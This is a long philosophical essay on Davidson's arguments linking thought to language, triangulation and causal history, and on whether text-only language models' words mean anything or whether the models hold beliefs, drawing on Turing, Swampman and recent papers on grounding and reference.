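In the second counter-case, error still requires another thinker, but the two need not share a language. People say that Malcolm's dog, barking at the foot of the oak, wrongly believes the cat is up there. They share no language with the dog, but they have no better way to explain its behaviour. So it seems possible to recognise another creature's perspective, and to find a mistake in it, without conversation.

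Davidson would say that no particular sentence captures what the dog believes, because nothing determines whether it thinks that a cat went up the tree or that a furry four-legged thing with whiskers did. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, replies with Davidson's own comparison to temperature scales. Several sentences may describe the dog's state equally well, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can describe the same temperature, while others, such as "the cat has turned into an acorn", don't fit. Davidson can't answer that the dog has no beliefs because it has no language, since that is what he is trying to prove.

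The dog is a weaker counterexample than the hillside, because the people who judge the dog mistaken have language. Refuting the third premise would require a creature without language to recognise another such creature's mistake. Ludwig claims only that this is possible on the face of it. Chimpanzees avoid a rival's gaze, but that doesn't establish that they recognise mistakes, since they may be only mindreaders.

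### Verheggen's defence

Claudine Verheggen thinks that triangulation does its two jobs together, and that critics go wrong by separating them. She defends this reading of Davidson in her part of *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, a book she wrote with Robert Myers. Ludwig's 2020 paper responds to the book, and Verheggen answers it in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020).

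She calls someone who has always lived alone a solitaire. Anyone who wants to say what a solitaire is thinking about faces two problems. The distance problem is to tell whether the solitaire is responding to the dog, to the light, or to something at the surface of her own body. The aspect problem is to tell which aspect of the dog she is responding to, such as its being a dog, being brown, or moving. Creatures like the lionesses solve the distance problem by triangulating without language, but this doesn't solve the aspect problem, because whatever they respond to shares endless properties with other things.

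Verheggen argues that only the thinker can settle which aspect matters, by treating some things as similar and others as different. She must be able to get this wrong, because if everything that seemed similar to her counted as similar, she would not be classifying things at all. She therefore needs the concept of objectivity, which is the distinction between how things seem to her and how they are.

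According to Verheggen, two speakers can have the concept of objectivity because they can disagree about something in front of them and settle the disagreement without either one's word alone deciding it. When a solitaire disagrees with her earlier self, she alone decides which view is right. Whatever seems right to her is right, so she has no use for the distinction between seeming right and being right. Verheggen argues by reductio, first granting that the solitaire has thoughts, then arguing that she could not have the concept of objectivity that thoughts require, and concluding that she had no thoughts.

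This raises a difficulty for the hillside case. Suppose the walker is a solitaire who sorts the distant figure under a private label, M. When she reaches the tree, she may decide that it was never an M, or that M covers withered trees seen from far away. If only her own verdict makes one of these decisions correct, she has not discovered a mistake. Ludwig's version avoids the difficulty by saying from the start that she thought there was a man.

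But a pair of speakers could also decide that M covers withered trees. Davidson himself makes a similar point against an idea that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, that a speaker uses a word correctly by using it as others do. Davidson asks why other people's behaviour should be the speaker's norm. All the sunflowers in a field turn to face the sun, but they aren't following a rule. Verheggen would presumably say that speakers settle a dispute about the tree by examining it, not by agreeing with each other. But the solitaire can examine the tree too. Verheggen needs to explain why a second look can correct two people but not one, and her reply to Ludwig doesn't.

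According to Verheggen, Ludwig imagines a solitary person named Robin who behaves just as people do and even makes sounds that anyone could readily interpret as English. The example raises the question of what a companion, Friday, would add if an interpreter can already make sense of Robin. Verheggen thinks the example begs the question, because Ludwig gives Robin a language without explaining what made it possible for him to have one. She also denies that anyone could interpret Robin just by watching him, because an interpreter would have to interact with him to find out which aspects of things his words are about. On her reading of Davidson, then, someone must actually have interpreted a speaker, and the mere possibility of interpretation is not enough.

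They also disagree about an assumption Ludwig calls Determination, which is that something we can specify independently determines what a thought is about. If what a person is thinking about were simply a basic fact about her, neither the distance problem nor the aspect problem would arise. Ludwig thinks Davidson's support for the assumption is circular, because it starts from the idea that meaning must be open to public view and extends this from language to thought on the ground that thought requires language. Verheggen can't find an argument for the assumption in Davidson's writings either, but she replies that philosophers who want to explain meaning shouldn't settle for calling it a brute fact. Her reply gives a good reason to look for an explanation but doesn't show that one exists.

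Verheggen complains that Ludwig explains neither how Robin solves the aspect problem nor why Robin doesn't have to. *Triangulation Triangulated* suggests that Robin doesn't have to, since it ends by suggesting that we can't understand thought from a purely third-person standpoint. But it doesn't explain what, from the first-person standpoint, makes Robin's thought about the dog and not about its colour. Until someone explains this, the hillside case doesn't decisively refute Davidson's argument. But that argument needs the claim that only communication can solve the aspect problem, and neither Davidson nor Verheggen has established it.

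### Four ways to have a use for a concept

Someone who accepts the third premise still has to decide what the second one requires. Ludwig finds two ambiguities in the requirement that a concept have a use. A creature may need to have applied the concept, or only to be able to apply it. And the concept may have to apply correctly, or it may be enough that it seems to the creature to apply. Together these give four readings, each with a different requirement for a candidate speaker.

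| | Correct application | Apparent application |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | It has conversed with real speakers and has rightly found some of them mistaken. | It has been through what seemed to it to be conversations and has found its partners mistaken, whether or not they existed. |
| Possible | It could converse with a real speaker and rightly find mistakes, even if it never has. | It has a bare disposition to respond as a speaker would if it seemed to be in a conversation. |

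Ludwig says that Davidson assumes the strictest reading, which requires actual and correct application. An adult with an ordinary past satisfies all four readings. Someone whose every conversation had been a hallucination would satisfy only the readings that require apparent application, unless she could also talk to real people when she met them. A creature that came into existence a minute ago with all the abilities of an adult speaker would satisfy only the readings that require possible application.

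Ludwig sees little reason to require actual application. We do acquire our basic concepts by using them, but whether we have them depends on the state we end up in. A teacher can test whether a pupil has the concept of a prime number by giving her some numbers to sort, without asking how she learned to do it. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion about both roles of triangulation, arguing that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be capable of taking part in it.

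Verheggen must disagree, because the aspect problem leads her to hold that only someone who has triangulated in language could have the concept of objectivity. If speakers fix what their words are about by using them with others, then the minute-old creature's words are not yet about anything, however well it talks. The demand for a history therefore depends on her claim that nothing else could fix what words are about.

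Ludwig is more tentative about whether application must be correct, and doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He imagines a brain in a vat whose states and experience exactly match an ordinary person's. It has never encountered a physical object, but it seems to be in as good a position as anyone to have the concept of one. The philosopher Barry Stroud argued that ruling out such cases requires a verification principle, which ties the meaning of a claim to our ability to establish whether it is true. Few philosophers now think they can defend such a principle without appealing to experience.

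If the third premise is true, even the weakest reading would preserve the link between thought and language, because a creature with only a disposition to converse would still need the abilities of a speaker. The readings differ on whether a thinker must actually have conversed, and whether its partners must have been real.

For a text-only language model, the two readings that require actual application raise the question whether its exchanges with people are conversations in Davidson's sense. Training on other people's conversations is not the same as having taken part in them. If possible and correct application is enough, the model's past is irrelevant, and the question is whether it could understand a real speaker and correctly judge that speaker to be mistaken. Davidson, however, thought the past mattered, and when he wrote about computers he required a history of dealings with people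 and things. Apparent application is the easiest requirement for a human being to meet, because there is no doubt that things seem some way to her. Whether things seem any way to a language model is in doubt, so this requirement may not be the easiest for a model to meet.

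## What did Davidson say about computers that answer in fluent English?

Davidson wrote about thinking machines in two essays of 1990, decades before any program could converse on any subject a person chose. In *Turing's Test* he asks whether good written answers could show that a computer thinks. In *Representation and Interpretation* he asks what a computer would need in order to have thoughts at all. He sees no reason in principle why an artefact could not think. A person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, so engineers could in principle build an object just like one. He is troubled by how little the usual evidence shows and by the kind of past the computer has.

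### The object at the terminal

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and has to decide which is the woman. The woman tries to help him, while the computer runs a program meant to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of trials in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview, and Davidson thought he was probably right. People still disagree about whether language models have passed the test and what it would show if they had, as Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?*

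Davidson sympathises with Turing's decision to hide the computer from the questioner. If he discovered that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would still regard the friend as a person. He also rejects the objection that Turing's test assumes behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. Turing assumes only that evidence of thought must be available to other people, and we have no other kind of evidence about anyone but ourselves.

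A score in the game is a poor measure of thought. Even a pebble wired up to give no response would get a score, and Davidson says it might not do badly, since the interrogator could take it for an especially truculent woman. Tricks also work in the short run. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes PC Therapist, a program that convinced five of ten judges at a 1991 contest that it was human. It did so by giving whimsical answers, which made its nonsense look playful. Conversely, an object that anyone could easily tell from a person might still think.

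So Davidson drops the comparison with the woman. In his Modified Test, a single object at a terminal answers questions in what look like English sentences, and the interrogator must decide whether the object thinks.

Davidson says that if the object's grammar is right, its answers fit the questions and each other, and it shows an apparent knowledge of the world, it would be too much to suppose that all this is an accident. Knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible, so there is thought somewhere behind the answers, but the interrogator can't tell whose it is. Somebody might be reading the questions and typing the replies, though the experimenter can rule this out by truthfully telling the interrogator that the object works alone. Even then, a programmer who understood English might have worked out how the words connect with things, and given the object only rules for connecting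 words with other words. In that case the object would mean nothing by the sentences on the screen, even though the sentences would have a meaning.

In ordinary life, we can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any particular thing he thinks, because we can see that he is human. But the interrogator has to find out what the object thinks to establish that it thinks at all, and for that he has to know what its words mean. They might mean what they mean in English, something entirely different, or nothing. The interrogator can only ask for more words, whereas Smith's interpreter could look at the rain while Smith spoke.

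The story about the programmer suits a computer of 1990 better than it suits a language model. No engineer wrote rules for how the model should use "dog"; it learned to use the word from text. But the text came from people who had met dogs and who meant something by what they wrote, so a sceptic can put those writers in the programmer's place. The sceptic can do this even when the model answers a new question and none of the writers wrote that answer, because Davidson's programmer didn't have to foresee particular answers either. He only had to supply the connections between words that the object uses to build its answers.

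### Bringing the object into the open

Davidson thinks Turing's test fails because "it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas critics often object that it looks only at the outside of the machine. To find out whether the words of the object being tested refer to anything, the interrogator needs to see how its responses depend on things and events that he can also observe.

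In Davidson's third version, the object is therefore no longer hidden behind a terminal, and the interrogator can watch it interact with the world and with him. If a dog walks in, he can observe whether the object responds to the dog and what the object says. Davidson elsewhere calls this three-way interaction triangulation.

The object's body therefore matters too. The object must be able to respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to learn that it does. Davidson says he doesn't know how much like a person it would have to be. He thinks it makes most sense to treat thought as a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child. Great differences in size, movement or perception would limit communication and, in his view, thought. The details of the sense organs matter less, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted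 people. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Davidson says Turing may be right about the skin, but he is less sure of it than Turing was.

Davidson argues in *Representation and Interpretation* that reading the computer's program wouldn't tell the interrogator what its answers mean, or whether they mean anything. The program would explain why the machine produces the marks it does, but it describes symbols by their form, not by what they stand for. He compares its reader to a drowsy man counting sheep who has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can still identify the animals by number, and list 3, 9, 10 and 11 in one group and the rest in another. But the list won't help him generalise about animals he hasn't counted yet, for example that goats have horns. Similarly, someone could identify every state of a computer in the vocabulary of its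 program and have no way to sort those states into beliefs and desires.

This argument resembles a more famous one by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a closed room, following a rulebook to match Chinese characters he didn't understand. Akoğlan points out that Searle thought a machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's, whereas Davidson asks to see more of what the machine does in the world. Davidson also warns that we can't conclude a device means nothing by its words just because the program it runs doesn't mention meaning.

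A text-only language model can't take the third test. Even if someone wheeled the computers into the room, a dog walking in wouldn't affect the model's output. The interrogator could type that a dog had come in, but the test would then be an exchange of words again. Akoğlan therefore argues that even if a language model someday passed Turing's test to everyone's satisfaction, we couldn't tell whether it was thinking until people could observe it in a world they shared with it. Akoğlan doesn't conclude that such models don't think, and Davidson's criticism of the test gives no reason to. Davidson's demand for a history goes further, because it concerns whether the model thinks at all, as well as whether we can tell.

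### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the object does well in the third test. The interrogator questions and watches it for a long time, and finds that it uses words just as he does. If it were a person, he could reasonably assume that it came to call dogs "dogs" by meeting some. Davidson says the interrogator can't assume this about a computer. An engineer may have given it sensors and a program that make it respond "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. Knowledge of dogs presumably played a part in the computer's history, but it may have been the engineer's knowledge.

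Davidson adapts an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that what a speaker's words mean depends on her past. In his example, a woman who has never seen or heard of a dog grows up among cogs, creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, and learns to call them "dogs". One day she meets a real dog and says "That's a dog". She is disposed to use the word on the same occasions as any English speaker, but her word applies to cogs, so what she has said is false. Present dispositions therefore don't settle what a word means. Davidson concludes that a computer which has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by "dog", and adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

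The example supports the conclusion but not the addition. The woman does mean something by "dog", and her history determines which animals she means, but this doesn't show that a speaker with no such history would mean nothing by any word. Davidson's other examples have a similar weakness. He says that nobody born long after the Civil War can remember it, however much she has heard about it. That is true, because remembering an event requires having been alive at the time, but she can still have beliefs about the war. Davidson would need to show that believing is like remembering in this respect.

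Davidson does say that it is unclear exactly what history each kind of thinking requires, and he allows that someone can come to know a person by correspondence. The interrogator can't infer an artefact's past from its appearance, as he can with people, but he can keep watching it until it has acquired a history. Turing had suggested giving a machine sense organs and teaching it as one teaches a child. Davidson remarks that Turing saw this as an economical way to produce a thinking machine, not as the only way.

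### What a person could do without

In *Representation and Interpretation* Davidson asks what could be taken away from a person and still leave a thinker. He argues that a thinker need not have been born. Many religious believers hold that God designed everything, which would make their neighbours artefacts, yet they still regard their neighbours as persons. A thinker need not be flesh and blood either. If silicon or reconstituted orange juice could do the same work, a thinker could be made of it, and Davidson says he wouldn't be greatly surprised to learn that his fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips. He is less sure whether a thinker could be any size and shape. He says that "what we could not interpret is not thought", so size and shape would matter if they kept the creature from communicating its beliefs and feelings.

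Davidson held that an object can have thoughts only if it can learn and has already learned a great deal from causal interaction with the world. Its thoughts about squid or sawdust must somehow trace back to samples of squid or sawdust.

Davidson applies this requirement to an imagined exact physical double of himself, created by chance when lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp. The double seems to recognise Davidson's friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. In an earlier version, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the same lightning destroys Davidson, and the double, whom he names Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson denies that Swampman recognises anyone, since it has never met anyone, and he can't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

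Many people find this hard to accept. In the comments on *Retraction Watch*, a Language Log post about the story, one reader thought Swampman clearly does know the friends' names, even though he never learned them. Another sided with Davidson, arguing that if a roll of dice happens to match someone's phone number, the dice contain no knowledge. The comparison is a little unfair, because the next roll will almost certainly be wrong, whereas Swampman will keep getting the names right.

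Davidson says in a footnote to the 1987 paper that an accidentally or artificially created object could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history, though he doesn't say how much. After a week in the house, Swampman will have met the friends and eaten at the table, and on Davidson's account its noises will have begun to mean something at some point in that week. Its friends will notice no improvement, because it spoke perfect English from the first day. If the ability to think comes in degrees, there need be no exact moment when Swampman began to think. It is still odd that it could start to think without any change in what it says or does.

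### The flight from Turin

Davidson then asks what engineers would have to add to a computer. A traveller can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 in the morning. The computer doesn't know this, he says, because it lacks the surrounding knowledge. It doesn't know what flights are, where Turin is, or that "Tuesday" names a day. He makes a similar point about chess. A player has to want to win, or at least understand winning, and understanding winning at chess requires some idea of what it is to win at anything, and of what rules and games are.

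Davidson applies his holism to machines too, so he thinks a computer would need a great many beliefs and desires to have even one. He accepts that a piece of information can be represented in a system, but he denies that the system has it until the system contains much of the basic information that people have.

This complaint largely doesn't apply to present language models. A model can explain what a flight is, place Turin in northern Italy, and point out that a traveller who turns up on Wednesday has missed the plane. Given that the journey takes two hours and that London is an hour behind, it can work out that the plane lands at 9:30. Davidson partly anticipated this. He wrote that it would be easy to add the missing facts about Turin and Tuesdays to the computer's memory, and possible in principle to add anything else that was needed. He also required beliefs to be consistent with one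 another. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and if she seems to deny it, we have probably misunderstood her. An interpreter can at least test a language model for this consistency, because it can produce many related sentences, which the timetable computer could not.

Desires are harder to give a computer. Davidson says ordinary desires compete with other things the person values, change with experience, and weaken after repeated frustration. A chess program that has lost ten thousand games still plays to win exactly as it did in the first. A language model can describe discouragement very well, but that description is more information and doesn't show that the model wants anything.

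Information doesn't provide the history Davidson requires either. A model can describe dogs flawlessly without ever having encountered one. It does have a history of a kind, and in one respect a better one than the computers Davidson knew, because it got its abilities from training on an enormous amount of text and not from a programmer's list of facts. But Davidson requires learning from causal interactions with the world, and the model has interacted only with text. Swampman can acquire the missing history by living among us for a while. The model can't do the same by talking with users, because those conversations normally leave its parameters unchanged and are only more text anyway. Whether the writings of people who have encountered dogs can substitute for encountering dogs depends on how words come to be about things, and philosophers disagree about that.

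### "Dog", "seven" and "if"

Davidson's requirement of causal contact may be too broad. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees with him that acting like a thinker isn't enough to make something a thinker, but thinks his argument about causal contact doesn't prove it. Kuczynski accepts Putnam's point that nobody can think about water, or about individuals such as Plato, without the right causal connection to them. But it doesn't follow that a creature without such connections can't think at all.

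Kuczynski's example is again a brain in a vat. It has never been in contact with water, so it has no thoughts about water. But it could dream about unicorns, and dreaming is a form of thinking. Kuczynski holds that it could also have the concept of a leg, because what makes something a leg is what it does for a creature. Someone who found out that she had always been a brain in a vat might conclude that her thoughts about Plato had been about nobody, but she would hardly conclude that she had never known what a leg was.

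How much this helps a computer depends on the word. "Dog" is a good case for Davidson because, like "water", it names a kind of thing that something else could perfectly resemble, which is why a cog isn't a dog. Kuczynski can grant that a system with no connection to dogs has no thoughts about dogs, but he would add that it might still think that some four-legged creature is chasing another, if it has the concepts of legs and movement.

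The word "seven" is much harder for Davidson, since nobody has been in causal contact with the number. According to Kuczynski, the philosopher Jerry Fodor answers that contact with instances is enough, as when someone gets the concept of two from pairs of shoes. But a text-only system may also meet that standard, because its input includes lists of seven items. Kuczynski thinks it is nonsense to call someone a better mathematician than her twin in the vat just because she has had contact with the outside world.

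Understanding "if" is largely a matter of knowing how to reason with it. The word doesn't stand for an object or a number that a speaker could be in contact with. Given "If it is Tuesday, the flight leaves at 8:30" and "It is Tuesday", one may conclude that the flight leaves at 8:30. Davidson's imaginary programmer could supply exactly this kind of connection between sentences. But "if" is no use without sentences to join, and a system can't believe the conditional about the flight unless it can have thoughts about flights.

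In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson says that it is only "in the most basic cases" that the objects we mention in describing a thought must have affected the thinker. He never claimed that a thinker must have met an example of every concept, and Kuczynski concedes in a note that Davidson may not explicitly state the view Kuczynski attributes to him. Davidson can therefore reply that "seven" and "if" get their content from their place in a large system of beliefs, many of them about things the believer has met. Without those beliefs, he can add, the believer would have nothing to count or reason about.

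The reply works well for "if". It is less convincing for "seven", because "if" can also join sentences about numbers, and a creature might have only a modest stock of beliefs, all about arithmetic. Davidson would say that this stock is too poor to count as thought. He can't say the same of a language model, which has a very rich stock of connected sentences but no contact with most of what they describe. To conclude that the model has no thoughts at all, he would have to show that this richness contributes nothing to thought without contact, and the point about the cogs doesn't show that.

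Kuczynski's own example is also hard to apply to computers. We readily believe that the brain in the vat thinks, because it is just like our own brains and we know what it is like to dream. A language model isn't like a brain in that way, so the example gives us no reason to think it has thoughts about legs, or even about seven. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

Ludwig questions whether a history is necessary, though he doesn't claim to settle the matter. If having a concept depends on a person's current state, her past is irrelevant, and Ludwig finds support for this in Davidson's own method. A radical interpreter watches what a speaker does to learn what he is disposed to do, including in situations that never arise. Ludwig argues that an interpreter who somehow knew all of these dispositions, and the speaker's environment, could interpret the speaker at once without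 knowing his past. By this standard, Swampman speaks English from the start, even though it never learned the language.

Ludwig's proviso about the environment still gives history a role in interpretation. The woman raised among cogs has the same dispositions as the rest of us, but because of her past, an interpreter should understand her against a background of cogs. The interpreter uses her history to choose between two interpretations of someone who plainly means something. Davidson also wants to use history to disqualify a speaker whom anyone could interpret easily. That fits badly with the end of *Turing's Test*, where he says Turing was right that the only test for thought and meaning is a human interpreter's ability to find them.

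If Ludwig's doubt is justified, a text-only model's unusual past doesn't count against it, but its present dispositions still might. Smith is disposed to say "It is raining" when rain falls on him, and so is Swampman. A text-only model is disposed to respond to the sentence "It is raining" but not to rain itself.

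## Can text alone connect a model's words to the world?

Text can causally link a language model to things its writers encountered. Suppose a dog bites a postman and he describes the bite in a letter to a newspaper. The dog is one of the causes of his letter. If the letter is in a language model's training text, the dog is also a very remote cause of what the model later writes about dog bites. Davidson held that thoughts about squid must somehow trace back to samples of squid, but that leaves open how long the causal chain may be and how many other people it may pass through.

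Such a trail could make the word "dog" in the model's output mean dog, as it does in a printed book. It could also make the model itself mean dog by the word, which would allow it to have beliefs about dogs. Davidson thought the object at the terminal might be like a book, whose words have meaning even though it has no beliefs. Most recent arguments about language models concern the meaning of their output, and showing that the models have beliefs takes a further argument.

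### Borrowed names

Human speakers also use words for things they have never encountered. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's statement is false, but it is still about Peano. Her only belief about him is wrong, so her knowledge can't be what connects the name to him. She got the name from people who already used it for Peano.

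A speaker can use a word to refer to something by relying on how other people use that word, which philosophers call deference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that deference works for language models too, because their training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention. In an example they quote from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor, because he doesn't intend to use the name as they did. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention would have to be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

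Even if deference works for models, Lucy has an advantage over them. She has never met Peano, but she has met plenty of people. A text-only model would have to rely on other speakers to fix what all its words for things outside text refer to.

### Do words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning, because words get their meaning on a particular occasion partly from the speaker's intentions, and models don't have intentions of the right kind.

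To support the first claim, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If it is false, her word meant the mammal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

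This might show only that a speaker's intentions settle which of a word's established meanings she is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add that any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. A speaker has to grasp the conventions of one of them, which requires some beliefs about what its words mean. Few speakers could state such beliefs, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit ones, which show in how a speaker's concepts guide her words. Sita's remark is about a mammal because her concept of the mammal led her to make it.

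Their case against models is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket, but this is true only when the word enters the model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that current models repeatedly replace each word's list with a new one that depends on the surrounding words. By the time the model produces its answer, it can have quite different lists for the two kinds of bat. The model can therefore distinguish the two meanings, though this doesn't show that either list is about bats.

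Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of program can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and cannot identify which it is processing. They say that any implicit beliefs a language model has are about which tokens tend to occur together. But a general-purpose mechanism can still learn something specific from what it processes, and we can't infer what it has learned from English from the fact that it could have processed a fish's brain activity.

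If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, readers supply all the meaning in a model's output. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false. They compare this to reading a sentence in a trail that an ant has accidentally left in the sand. On their view, models' output is meaningless, and models have no beliefs about dogs.

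### Meaning by inheritance

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model's words could inherit meaning in a similar way. The obvious difficulty is that a language model composes new sentences rather than copying existing ones.

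Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from a corpus. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence meaningless because the words fell into that order by accident. A second program replaces each name in a sentence with another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

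They think a language model preserves a more general property they call intelligibility. Text is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of its language. Models trained on intelligible text almost always produce intelligible text, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a model's new sentences can inherit both the meanings of their words and whatever makes those words intelligible together.

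Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't really sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose English words meant very different things, but the grammar and the statistics of the corpus stayed the same. A model would learn the same numbers and produce the same output. But a photocopier would also print the same marks whichever language the page was in, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are normally meaningful. Their better point is that a copy must not alter the text too much. It is hard to say how much a model can alter the text before its sentences stop inheriting meaning from it.

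If a model's words can inherit their meaning from its training text, its word "dog" means dog because the people who wrote that text used the word that way. This inheritance doesn't give the model beliefs, just as owning a biography of Shakespeare doesn't give a library beliefs about him.

Lederman and Mahowald's next example does bear on belief. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre. But nobody in the corpus had used that name for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from an earlier use. In a second example, even the things named are new, because a model draws a picture out of keyboard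 characters, names its parts, and describes it using those names.

Perhaps a person's intentions make the new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback in training, the model's builders, the user and the reader. They doubt that the builders' purposes can matter, because one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to someone only in the first team's version. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, since a randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the same request. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but an account based on readers would count too many things as language. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, though the frog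 wouldn't be speaking English.

On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the new names as some evidence that models have intentions and beliefs, at least if a system has the beliefs that best explain its behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. A reader can work out who is meant from the rest of the description, which uses only existing words, and this may be why the name seems to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the reply that the new names don't mean anything, but they think it denies something that seems plainly true.

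### Speaking without mental states

Grindrod thinks looking for mental states behind a model's words is a mistake. He argues that a sentence gets its meaning mostly from its relation to an existing language.

Grindrod adapts an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a name. A producer can meet and recognise the person who has the name, and so can add new information about her. Consumers rely on the information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but can still use it perfectly well. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every word they use, so they depend on people who have met dogs for the word "dog" in the way we depend on people who met Aristotle for his name.

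Evans thought that a speaker had to intend to take part in a particular practice of using a name, mainly because different people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the later conversation might settle whom the name refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example of why something must settle it. If "Muhammad" simply referred to whoever was the main source of a model's information about that name, then a model's output about the credit score of a customer called Muhammad might refer to a famous boxer. The rest of the conversation would make it fairly clear that it didn't. But relying on the rest of the conversation has the odd consequence that the customer's reply could help to fix what the model's earlier output referred to.

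Grindrod's other theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. She holds that people keep using a word because its past uses helped speakers and hearers. A new use of the word gets its meaning from this history, even if no particular mental state accompanies it. The ant's trail has no such history, since it resembles English only by coincidence, but a model writes "dog" because of how people have used the word before.

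Grindrod argues that words can be meaningful without mental states behind them. If he is right, a model's output is meaningful, but we can't infer from this that the model believes anything.

### What feedback might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask instead when a model's internal states are about something, and they give two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Grindrod illustrates the second condition with a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. We can call this a mistake because the frog's ancestors had tongues and brains that were good at catching flies.

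Text might satisfy the first condition, since people write about dogs partly because of what dogs do. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, when engineers adjust a model to give better answers. If a model says that Dalmatian puppies are born with spots, a rater marks the answer down because they are born without them, and training makes a correct answer more probable. The answer's success therefore depends on what puppies look like, and not merely on which words usually follow "puppies".

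But the rater probably didn't look at a puppy. If she wrongly thought that the puppies had spots at birth, training would have rewarded the mistake. Training selects for agreement with raters, and so for truth only to the extent that the raters are right. Natural selection in frogs didn't depend on anyone's judgment in this way, because frogs that missed too many flies starved.

Grindrod objects that models were already impressive without later training on feedback, so it would be odd if that training made the difference between having states about the world and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that this training has since become more central to what models can do. In any case, if the question is what training selected a state for, it doesn't matter much how far the training improved the model.

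They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the positions of the pieces. This gives the suggestion some support, but text about dogs doesn't determine most facts about dogs the way a list of moves determines where every piece is.

Their conclusion is also modest, because they say a system can have states about the world without having a mind or understanding language. They add that a model's states might not match human concepts, so a state that has something to do with dogs might not be about just the animals we call dogs. Davidson requires much more than this of a believer, including a large network of other beliefs.

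### Identical models with different pasts

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions:

1. Models handle only the forms of words and understand no meanings.
2. They understand how expressions relate to one another, for example that a dog is an animal, but not how expressions relate to the world.
3. They understand both, because the pattern of relations among their words resembles the pattern among things.
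4. They understand both, but their words refer to things because of a chain of communication, as in Lucy's case.
5. They understand how expressions relate to one another, but only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can also refer to things.

Søgaard argues for a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. He places Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth, although they also allow that prediction alone may sometimes be enough.

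Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first position, since they deny that even "and" means anything in a model's output. An electrical circuit can follow the same rule as "and", giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without joining any statements. They say a model must have statements to join in order to mean *and*. Søgaard finds the first position hard to take seriously, because models draw sensible inferences from sentences they have never seen.

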